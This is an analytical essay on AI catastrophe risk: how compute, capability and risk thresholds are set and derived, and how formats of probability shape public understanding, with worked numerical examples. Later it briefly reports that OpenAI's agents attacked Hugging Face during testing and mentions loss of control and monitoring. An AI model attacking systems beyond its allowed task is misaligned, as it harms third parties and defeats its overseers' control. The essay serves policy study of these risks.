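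| Exceedance curve | yes, for the smaller disasters | yes, for the same kind of harm | yes | good, if it has a range | yes, for most purposes |
| Clock | no | no | yes, though IMD's has not yet | poor, because minutes look exact | little, beyond showing direction |
| Verbal rating | only if the words have numerical definitions | only on the same scale | yes | partly, because it is vague without giving a range | only if each word triggers a set action |

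## Setting the level of risk that is too much

A probability of catastrophe can't show whether a model is safe enough to release until somebody decides how much risk is acceptable. AI companies and lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing this threshold, and instead limit things that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or its score on a test. Each of these limits implies an accepted level of risk, but the companies and lawmakers usually don't state it.

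### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can explain clearly how to make a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

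| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | computing used in training | what a model can do in tests | probability and size of harm |
| Who can check it | anyone with the training records | anyone with access to the model and good tests | nobody directly, though outsiders can review the estimate |
| How it fails | better methods produce dangerous models with less computing | tests leave out attackers, users and abilities that the model hides | the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more |

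A regulator can apply a compute threshold before anyone has used the model, but the amount of compute is a poor guide to a model's danger. Suppose, as a made-up example, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations today is above California's threshold, but two years later a company could train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations and fall below it.

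The forum considers compute useful at best as a first filter, and experts broadly agree. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable averaged 1.20. Using compute to pick out models for closer study averaged 0.68, though respondents from the private sector leaned slightly against it.

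Most company frameworks use capability thresholds. Testers can measure capabilities now, whereas risk thresholds rely on estimates. The experts gave a rating of 1.23 to the statement that unreliable estimates make risk thresholds hard to set and apply.

### How other industries set limits

The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aviation regulators reached this number by dividing up an accident rate. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that a plane has about 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share:

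1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The assumption of 100 failures was arbitrary, but the accident rate came from records of real flights.

A chemical plant can have accidents of very different sizes, so a single number isn't enough. Some regulators draw a limit on an exceedance curve instead, allowing lower frequencies for larger death tolls. The highest acceptable yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people is then

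F = C / N^a

where *C* sets how strict the limit is and *a* sets how steeply it falls. A British criterion cited by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. The next table extends that point to other death tolls, first with an exponent of 1 and then with an exponent of 2.

| Deaths, at least | Highest yearly chance if *a* = 1 | Highest yearly chance if *a* = 2 |
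|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 640 quadrillion |

With an exponent of 1, a disaster ten times as large has to be ten times as rare. Someone who thinks one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than ten accidents with 100 deaths each would choose an exponent above 1.

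Nobody set these limits with extinction in mind. Hubinger's forecast of 10% in ten years is about 800 million times the less strict limit in the last row. But no one could show that a technology met a limit of 1 in 80 billion, because the argument that it did would be far more likely than that to contain a mistake.

Limits also differ within one country. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed treating an accident that kills 50 people as an intolerable risk if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths (an exponent of 1), it is 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, ten times stricter than the other British criterion. The two criteria reflect different judgments about how much risk people should have to bear, so better data wouldn't settle which is right.

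### Why these limits don't transfer directly

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit invited people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds with AI companies and researchers. According to the OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants saw two obstacles to copying those industries. AI systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, which makes their risks difficult to estimate. Nobody can list everything people will do with a chatbot in the way an aircraft engineer can list how a rudder might fail.

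Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. This is a fair point, since the 1975 core-melt estimate was within a factor of ten of the later worldwide record. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* adds that producing poor estimates helped the nuclear industry make better ones, because experts had to publish their methods and face criticism. But nuclear analysts studied machines with known parts and one purpose. The nuclear example is a good reason to start estimating AI risks now, but a weaker reason to let the first estimates decide whether a company may release a model.

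The participants also warned against applying the same standard to every risk. Cybercrime has a long record, so analysts can compare their estimates with past losses. There is no such record of AI systems escaping human control, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would be much harder to apply to that risk.

### From an accepted risk to a test score

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first set a risk threshold by deciding how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level. The company would rely mainly on these capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. The proposal starts with risk because that is what people ultimately care about, so it justifies the capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues would not rely on risk estimates directly because the estimates are still too unreliable, but they think risk thresholds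 should play a more direct part if the estimates improve.

The experts in the survey gave lukewarm support to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, rating it 0.56 on average. They gave an average rating of 1.22 to using risk thresholds to inform release decisions.

A worked example shows how the derivation goes. All its numbers are invented, although the starting point matches the first British criterion. Suppose a society will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI causes an event that kills 1,000 people. Ten developers each have a model that could contribute to such an event in five scenarios, so an equal split gives each developer, for each scenario,

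0.0001 ÷ (10 × 5) = 0.000002

or 2 in a million a year. If people make five attempts a year in each scenario with each developer's model, the chance that one attempt succeeds can be at most

0.000002 ÷ 5 = 0.0000004

or 4 in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing this through trials alone would take about 7.5 million attempts without a success. Each trial would have to be a realistic attempt to kill 1,000 people, from getting the materials to releasing the weapon, so nobody could ethically run even one.

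The developer can instead split an attempt into parts. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the model's safeguards, obtain instructions that work, and then carry out the rest of the plan. If the chance of getting past the safeguards is *b* and the chance of completing the rest is *r*, the highest acceptable chance *c* that the model's instructions work is

c = 0.0000004 / (b × r)

The next table assumes that one attacker in 1,000 with working instructions manages the rest.

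| How often attackers get past the safeguards | Highest acceptable rate of working instructions |
|---|---|
| every time | 0.04% |
| 1 time in 100 | 4% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 40% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 100%, so ability no longer matters |

Each row pairs a capability threshold with the safeguards that justify it. In the second row, the developer has to add safeguards or stop once the model produces working instructions more than 4% of the time. These limits are comparatively easy to test. About 75 requests with no working answer would support a rate of 4% or less, and about 300 failed attempts to get past the safeguards, with no successes, would support a safeguard failure rate of 1 in 100 or less.

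A few hundred tests can replace 7.5 million only because the last factor, 1 in 1,000, is a judgement about attackers rather than something tested. If the true value is 1 in 100, the acceptable rate falls from 4% to 0.4%. The derivation also assumes that attackers would fail without the model. If some would succeed anyway, the society has to decide whether its limit covers all attacks or only the increase caused by AI.

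The equal split is also a choice, and a developer with a hundred vetted users probably needs a smaller share than one with a hundred million public users. If an eleventh developer arrives, every share has to shrink from 2 in a million to about 1.8 in a million. Without any split, each developer might apply the whole 1 in 10,000 to each of its scenarios. All ten could then truthfully say they had met the limit, while the total risk was about 0.5% a year, 50 times what the society had accepted.

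### What a capability threshold hides

Companies rarely publish a derivation like this one, so readers see only the capability threshold. Suppose a company announces that it will act when its model gives working instructions half the time. With the safeguards in the second row of the table, that threshold implies a yearly risk of

5 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000025

for one scenario, or 1 in 40,000. If every developer did the same in every scenario, the total would be about 1 in 800 a year, more than 12 times the accepted risk. The company may never have done this calculation, but its threshold still corresponds to a level of risk.

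SaferAI makes the same point with an imagined argument about whether a set of safeguards is strong enough. One person thinks a disaster with more than a million deaths is quite likely despite the safeguards. The other puts the probability at 5% and considers that acceptable, because doing nothing seems at least as risky. Testing the model again could not resolve this, because they disagree about the probability and, even if they agreed on it, might disagree about how much risk to accept.

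A capability threshold also stays the same when other parts of the risk change. If the number of attempts rises from 5 to 50 a year, the risk rises tenfold even though the model's test score hasn't changed. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds used alone can fail to account for how people use a system after release.

Company staff seem less willing than other experts to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. When asked whether companies should set capability thresholds at the point where the risk probably becomes unacceptable, survey respondents outside the private sector averaged 0.70 and those in it averaged −0.08. This doesn't show a motive. Staff may know better than outsiders how unreliable the estimates are, but a company also avoids having to defend a risk threshold if it doesn't publish one.

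### Thresholds in late 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing every stage.

OpenAI had suspected this for several weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, when the company could not rule out the Critical level, it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Acting before the result was certain is a sensible way to use a capability threshold, because a company that waits for proof may pass the threshold before it acts. The designation required stronger safeguards for release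 but did not include an estimate of how likely Astra was to contribute to a catastrophe, with or without them.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Where CB-2 begins depends partly on what counts as significant, and careful readers could disagree about that.

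The consequences of crossing a threshold matter as much as its position. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed the companies to pausing if adequate safeguards weren't available. Anthropic revised its scaling policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning has some force, since a pause by one company may do little good if a less careful rival takes its place. But whether Anthropic will pause now depends partly on how close its rivals are, which is unrelated to how dangerous its own model is.

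The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, does not set a number either. It lets signatories choose their own limit but requires them to explain it. They have to define measurable tiers of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and may add estimates of the risk itself. They also have to leave a safety margin and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they have to take measures to reduce it before going ahead.

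No major developer seems to publish a numerical risk threshold, meaning the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. SaferAI found none when Claude 3 Opus was a current model. OpenAI comes closest because it defines severe harm numerically, but it sets no acceptable probability for it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, is the newest proposal and would add another substitute. It suggests that companies agree on shared capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model has a perplexity of 20 if it gives the words that actually come next an average probability of 1 in 20 (using a geometric mean). To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

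OpenAI gives no value for that threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The published values also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity may track general ability better than compute does, but like compute, it doesn't measure the probability of harm.

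### Comparing the limit with an uncertain estimate

A company with a numerical limit still has to decide which version of its risk estimate to compare with that limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limit is 2 in a million a year and an analyst's central estimate is 1 in a million. She is 90% sure that the true risk is between a tenth of her estimate and ten times it, and she thinks it is as likely to be above the estimate as below it.

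| Version of the estimate | Yearly risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 1 in a million | yes |
| Average | 2.7 in a million | no |
| Upper end of the 90% range | 10 in a million | no |

The table assumes that her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On that assumption, the true risk has a 31% chance of being above the limit, although the central estimate is half the limit.

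The average is the best candidate for the probability of the event, because it weights each possible value of the risk by how likely that value is. A society that has accepted a risk of 2 in a million should reject this model until the developer reduces the risk or has better evidence that it is low. Comparing the limit with the central estimate would favour companies that know little about their models, because a wider range of possible values raises the average but leaves the central estimate unchanged.

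Using the upper end of the range is more cautious and rewards companies for learning more about the risk. If the analyst could narrow her range to a factor of two in each direction, the upper end would fall to 2 in a million and the model would barely pass. But for the worst scenarios the range may span several orders of magnitude, and then no model would pass, however safe it was.

A safety margin is a compromise that also accounts for bias in risk estimates. The experts rated the concern that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold at 1.44. If a regulator thinks companies' estimates are typically three times too low, it can require an average estimate below a third of the limit. The regulator will have to guess the right margin until it can compare some estimates with outcomes, perhaps for smaller cyberattacks.

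Because the estimates are so poor, the experts were evenly balanced on a strict rule against releasing a model over the risk threshold (average rating 0.00), but they strongly supported further scrutiny of such a model (1.49). Many also favoured two limits, one above which a risk is unacceptable and one below which it needs no further action. Between the two, a company would have to reduce the risk unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. British safety regulators use this principle, called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). This approach makes a decision depend less on whether an estimate falls just above or below a single line.

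### Who should set the limit

A company profits from releasing a model, but most of the people who would die in a catastrophe have no say in the decision. Of all the statements in the survey, the experts most firmly rejected the one that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They also leaned against letting governments alone set them (−0.42) and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). Their answers are informative but not representative of the public, because the sample came mainly from a network of policy experts and 31% of those who gave a location were in the United States.

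Some respondents doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. The doubt is reasonable for capability thresholds, since few people can judge what a score on a hacking test implies. It is much less convincing for the risk threshold, because choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 depends mostly on values. Participants in the OECD discussion warned that a precise probability can make such a choice look purely technical.

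The experts gave similar, moderate support to setting the threshold by expert opinion, by limits from other industries, and by weighing costs against benefits. They were neutral about basing it on the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. A driver chooses the trip and benefits from it, so the risk people accept on the road is a poor guide to the risk a company may impose on them.

Responsibilities could be divided to fit these differences. A legislature could choose the risk threshold after public debate, a technical agency could divide it among developers and turn each share into capability thresholds, and accredited outsiders could test the models. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most appropriate body to ultimately define risk thresholds. Only a public authority can make the division binding, because no company can limit the risk its competitors take.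 SaferAI adds that imposing a risk tolerance would be easier for a regulator than rewriting capability thresholds whenever the technology changes.

OpenAI wrote in November that society must decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. But InfoCom notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

### Moving the threshold after reaching it

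In August 2026, shortly before it designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (The Free Press Journal) reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI described the changes as a tightening. One of them, new monitoring, adds about 20% to the computing required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

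A company has good reasons to revise a threshold at such a moment. It knows much more about a dangerous ability once it has a model with that ability, and a test written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. The EU's code also requires at least one tier that each model hasn't reached, so a company must add a tier when a model reaches the highest one. Astra is already at OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI will presumably need to define another.

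The danger is that the company loosens its threshold when it has the most to lose by stopping. By then it has paid for the training, its rivals are close behind, and its staff have worked with the model for months without a disaster, which may reassure them more than it should. Outsiders who see only the old and new thresholds can't tell whether the company learned something or just didn't want to stop.

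Another problem is that a threshold that applies only at release comes too late for a model that does damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In 2024, the experts rated checking models before release at 1.46 but checking them during training at only 0.83, though they might answer differently now. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release.

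Publishing the derivation would make it harder to move a threshold without a good reason. In the worked example, a company that wants to raise its threshold from 4% to 40% has to claim that its safeguards are ten times stronger, that attackers are ten times less likely to complete their plans, or that it should be allowed ten times the risk. Outside testers can check the first claim by trying to get past the safeguards, and weapons experts can debate the second. Whoever set the risk limit has to decide on the third, and the company shouldn't be the one who set it.

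## How the form of the figure changes public understanding

The unit can change people's own estimates as well as their reactions to other people's. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. When it later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events and asked for the chance as "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

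### Two answers from the same people

The participants came from Prolific, a survey recruitment website, and Williams describes them as largely from the UK and the US. For the second question, they saw ten examples of known probabilities before filling in the X. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States.

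| Median chance by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after examples | First answer ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government could justify almost any safety budget with the first estimate and almost none with the second.

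The 2% had looked plausible because it fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director recalls first wondering whether he could have skipped the tournament and asked random people on the internet. The second survey suggests that the 2% fell within that range partly by luck.

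AI's share of the total risk hardly changed, going from 40% in the first pair of medians to 50% in the second. Participants seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other dangers but almost no idea how large any of them is.

### Format or examples?

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell from these results which of them lowered the answers. People were also answering for a second time, and some may have given lower answers because they thought harder.

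The format may well be to blame, because someone who thinks in whole percentages can't give any answer between 0% and 1%. One reader commented on the institute's announcement of the results that people see percentages in election forecasts and odds in lotteries, so each format may bring a different range of numbers to mind. Another reader suspected that the examples influenced people's answers. Karger's team found some evidence for this when it repeated the survey without the lowest examples and several people chose the lowest number still listed. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have used the lowest number to mean "very unlikely".

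A study would need four randomly chosen groups to separate the two explanations. Two groups would give percentages and two would fill in "1 in X", and only one group in each pair would see the examples. If the examples are responsible, people who see lightning listed as 0.0003% should also give tiny percentages. The second reader proposed a simpler version with two groups. One would see rare events as percentages, and the other would see common events, such as rolling a five with a die, as "1 in X".

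Examples can also make an answer more accurate. In the same interview, Karger asked his host for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and he said the true value was around 1 in 50,000. But this was one person and one question, and nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction by AI against a known value.

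Even a question without examples can distort the answer. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked about them. If so, the 5% may be too high because of the question and the 1 in 15 million too low because of the examples, so neither is safe to publish as what the public believes.

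When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karger in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on both groups, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect could be far smaller and still matter. If the second format lowered the AI experts' median of 3% by a factor of only 1,000, the new median would be about 1 in 33,000.

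### What experiments on other risks suggest

Most research on risk formats concerns medicine rather than AI. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reviews this research with a focus on Covid-19. People generally find a 5% chance less worrying than 1 in 20, and 1 in 20 less worrying than 10 in 200, although all three are equal. The second difference apparently arises because ten victims seem like more than one.

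This may be compatible with the extinction survey, where the "1 in X" question produced much lower estimates, because readers in the medical studies reacted to a number they were given, while the survey's participants had to choose one. If 1 in 1,000 sounds more alarming than 0.1%, a person who wants to express mild concern will pick a smaller chance when answering in the "1 in X" format. This could explain part of the drop, but it probably doesn't explain the full factor of 600,000.

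Another weakness of the "1 in X" format is that a larger X means a smaller risk. Schneider and colleagues warn that some readers compare the Xs and conclude that 1 in 700 is riskier than 1 in 500. The public's medians could mislead readers in the same way, because the X is larger for AI (1 in 30 million) than for all causes together (1 in 15 million). Writing them as 1 in 30 million and 2 in 30 million solves this. For risks below 1%, frequencies like these can be easier to read than percentages, which need decimals.

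**Words and numbers.** Schneider and colleagues also report that people overestimated the risk of vaccine side effects when they read only the official terms, such as "common" or "very rare". A company that rates a danger as "very low" might therefore alarm some readers more than its numerical estimate would. People can also disagree about what counts as a low number. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%, five times the AI experts' median.

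The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "unlikely" as a probability of 0% to 33%. Both of the public's medians for AI count as unlikely on that scale. Readers understood the IPCC's statements better when the number appeared beside the word every time than when it appeared only in a separate table.

Words can affect decisions even when people understand them as intended. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in the UK a series of five lottery tickets, each with a chance to win £2. Randomly chosen participants saw the chance of winning as a number, from 1% to 99%, and the rest saw an IPCC phrase, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Everyone named the lowest price they would accept for each ticket. A computer then made a random offer, so participants had a financial incentive to name their true price.

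For medium and high chances, people who saw words asked for less money, even when they had translated the words into the intended numbers. Bodenberger and Thommes conclude that people dislike being unsure what a phrase means and so value the ticket less.

We can't infer from this result how people respond to a phrase like "very low risk of catastrophe". The experiment was about winning money, and the difference appeared at medium and high chances of winning, whereas companies describe AI catastrophes as unlikely losses. Earlier research that Bodenberger and Thommes cite suggests that people may dislike vague odds only when a gain is likely. The experiment does show that the form of a probability can change what people do, not just how they describe their feelings.

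Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, which can raise the average in a survey about an unlikely event. In an invented example, 80 people put a risk at 2% and 20 people who have no idea write 50%. The median is 2%, but the mean is 11.6%. In the survey at the Harvard talk in March 2026, the median answer before the talk was 40–60%, an option labelled "roughly a coin flip". Kestin and Soares also asked people how confident they were, and only 17% were very or completely confident. Offering "I don't know" as a separate answer would be better still.

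### One survey, several headlines

A journalist can choose among several correct numbers from the same survey. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and at least 38% of respondents gave a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. An editor could therefore print any of these headlines:

- Typical AI researcher sees a 1 in 20 chance of disaster
- AI researchers put the risk of disaster at 16% on average
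- More than a third of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster

Headlines about the same survey of researchers could report the median answer, the mean, or the share of answers above a threshold. The median describes the researcher in the middle. The mean is pulled up by a minority with very high answers. The share above a threshold shows how common serious concern is, but not how high the answers go. A reader who saw all three headlines on different days might think that researchers were changing their minds.

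A newspaper with room for one sentence would probably do best to report the median and the range of the middle 90% of answers, which was 0% to 70%. It should also give the right number of people. Reports often cite the survey's 2,778 respondents, but Kestin and Soares note that only 1,321 of them answered this version of the question.

The difference between two groups' forecasts can also be given as a ratio or in percentage points. The next table shows both for AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

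| Median forecast by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI, first private answers | 6% | 0.5% | 12 | 5.5 |
| Extinction by AI, final answers | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, final answers | 12% | 2.13% | 6 | 10 |

The groups' disagreement about extinction halved over the months of debate when measured in points, but as a ratio it stayed at roughly an order of magnitude. The choice of measure also affects which subject appears to have divided the groups more, since the ratio is larger for extinction and the gap in points is larger for catastrophe.

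Karger thinks the right measure depends on the decision. Someone who multiplies the probability by the cost of a disaster should look at the ratio between estimates, because an estimate eight times as high justifies spending eight times as much. Someone who wants to bring the risk below a fixed limit, such as 5%, needs to know how each estimate compares with that limit.

### From "more than 10%" to "80 to 90%"

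The September 2026 coverage shows how a figure changes as people repeat it. According to Common Dreams, Jacob Coxon's resignation post had 153 million views in its first 36 hours. The post gave no probability, but a few hours later Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within ten years.

Some writers who repeated the figure dropped "more than", which turned a lower limit into a central estimate, and one moved the deadline to 2030. Together, these changes would lead a reader to believe that Hubinger had predicted a 10% chance of extinction within about four years.

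The Korea Times column *AI race needs a brake pedal*, about the same events, instead used Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years. Hubinger's figure covers a third of that time, so with a constant hazard it implies a higher yearly risk than even the top of Hinton's range. A reader who overlooks the different time periods might think that Hinton is at least as worried as Hubinger.

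The columnist, Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded an organisation that brings governments and AI companies together to discuss safety, then restated Hinton's range as an 80% to 90% chance of survival. The subtraction is correct, but the new figure sounds like a broader claim than the old one. The 80% to 90% includes outcomes in which AI kills half of humanity, because humanity would not have ended. It also doesn't account for nuclear war or any other danger unrelated to AI, so it isn't the chance that humanity survives the next thirty years.

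Restating a risk as a chance of survival can change decisions. Schneider and colleagues report that people are more likely to choose a medical treatment when told that 95% of patients survive than when told that 5% die. The form also affects how impressive a policy sounds. If a treaty cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%, its supporters could say that it halved the risk, and its opponents could say that it raised the chance of survival by only an eighth.

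Miailhe gave both versions, as Schneider and colleagues recommend, and called the original range alarming. He used the survival figure to argue that governments can still make the safer outcome more likely. But later in the column he referred to the "safer four-fifths of Hinton's odds", which keeps only the lower end of the survival range. Someone who quoted that phrase alone would turn Hinton's 10% to 20% risk into a flat 20%.

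### Concern, trust and support for action

People may give very different numbers in different formats and still want the same policies. Karger suggests that experts and superforecasters who disagree tenfold about the risk might both support making AI companies liable for harm.

Some polls have measured support for action without mentioning a probability. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares collected answers from three groups to the statement's exact wording.

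| Group | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | about 40% |
| 89 people at the Harvard talk, before it began | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same 89 people, afterwards | March 2026 | 96% |

Most of the voters agreed with the statement, which contains no number. We can't tell whether they would still agree after reading that the risk is 2%, or 1 in 30 million. A pollster could find out by adding one of those numbers to the statement for a random subset of respondents.

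The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, so it can't represent the public, and only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. Because 93% agreed at the start, overall agreement had little room to increase, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

The talk's apparent effect on people's estimates depends on the statistic used. The median moved up one band, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. But the mean rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. A journalist could defensibly use either "Talk raises fear of extinction by 20 points" or "Most listeners unmoved by talk" as a headline.

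The share of people who felt very or completely confident also rose, from 17% to 28%. The increase was largest among those who had known little about the subject. A single evening is a weak reason to become more confident about a question on which experts disagree so widely. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

The event had no comparison group, such as an audience for a talk by a sceptic, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Kestin, who chaired the discussion, did put counterarguments to Soares. The event tested the effect of an hour of argument, so its results are little evidence of the effect of reading a probability in a newspaper.

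People are more likely to use information from a source they trust. Bodenberger and Thommes cite studies in which speakers preferred to give probabilities in words and listeners preferred numbers. Vague words let a speaker keep some credibility after a wrong forecast, which may be one reason AI companies use phrases like "very low".

Frightening messages hold people's attention, but research on climate change suggests that they can leave people numb or make them stop listening. IMD could test whether its AI Safety Clock has this effect by showing some people the clock and others a plain list of the same events, then comparing what each group believes, how worried they are and what they want governments to do.

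### A model public statement

Schneider and colleagues distinguish persuading people, which succeeds if they do what the campaign asks, from informing them, which succeeds if they understand the information and can use it to decide for themselves. The following statement, whose estimates are invented, is meant to inform. It uses the imaginary panel whose five members gave answers from 0.01% to 50%, and the earlier definition, in which an AI system kills more than 1,000 people against its operators' orders.

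> We think there is about a 1% chance that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, an AI system will do something its operators have forbidden or tried to stop and more than 1,000 people will die as a result. We think there is a 99% chance that this will not happen. A 1% chance is the same as the chance of drawing a black ball from a bag of 10,000 balls, of which 100 are black. Our figure is the middle answer from five panellists, whose answers ranged from 1 black ball in 10,000 to 5,000 in 10,000. These are judgements, because no event of this kind has happened. We have published each panellist's answer and reasons. For comparison, one British safety criterion treats an accident that kills 1,000 people as an unacceptable risk if its chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is about 10 black balls in 10,000 over ten years. Our figure does not include attacks by people using an AI system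 that obeys them, or a takeover in which nobody dies.

The 1% and the period it covers appear in the same sentence so that readers don't mistake the 1% for a yearly risk. Every frequency is out of 10,000 balls, so readers can compare them without converting. A hundred black balls may sound more worrying than 1%, but readers see both, along with the 99%. Using a bag of balls also avoids implying that the figure comes from a count of 10,000 past decades.

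The AI risk is compared with a limit for an event of the same size. Lightning would be a poor comparison because its 1 in 300,000 is one person's lifetime chance of being killed by it. A reader could conclude that the AI risk is 3,000 times as great, even though the two numbers describe different kinds of event over different periods.

Newspapers will shorten the statement, so the panel should write the short version too: "Panel puts the chance of a deadly loss of control over AI at 1% by the end of 2036, but its members' answers range from 0.01% to 50%." If an editor cuts the second half, readers will think the panel's members agreed.

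Before publishing, the panel should test the statement on people who know nothing about the subject. They could answer a few questions from memory, such as when the period ends, whether the panellists agreed, and whether the 1% includes a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help. If many people get the last question wrong, the exclusions belong next to the number instead of at the end.
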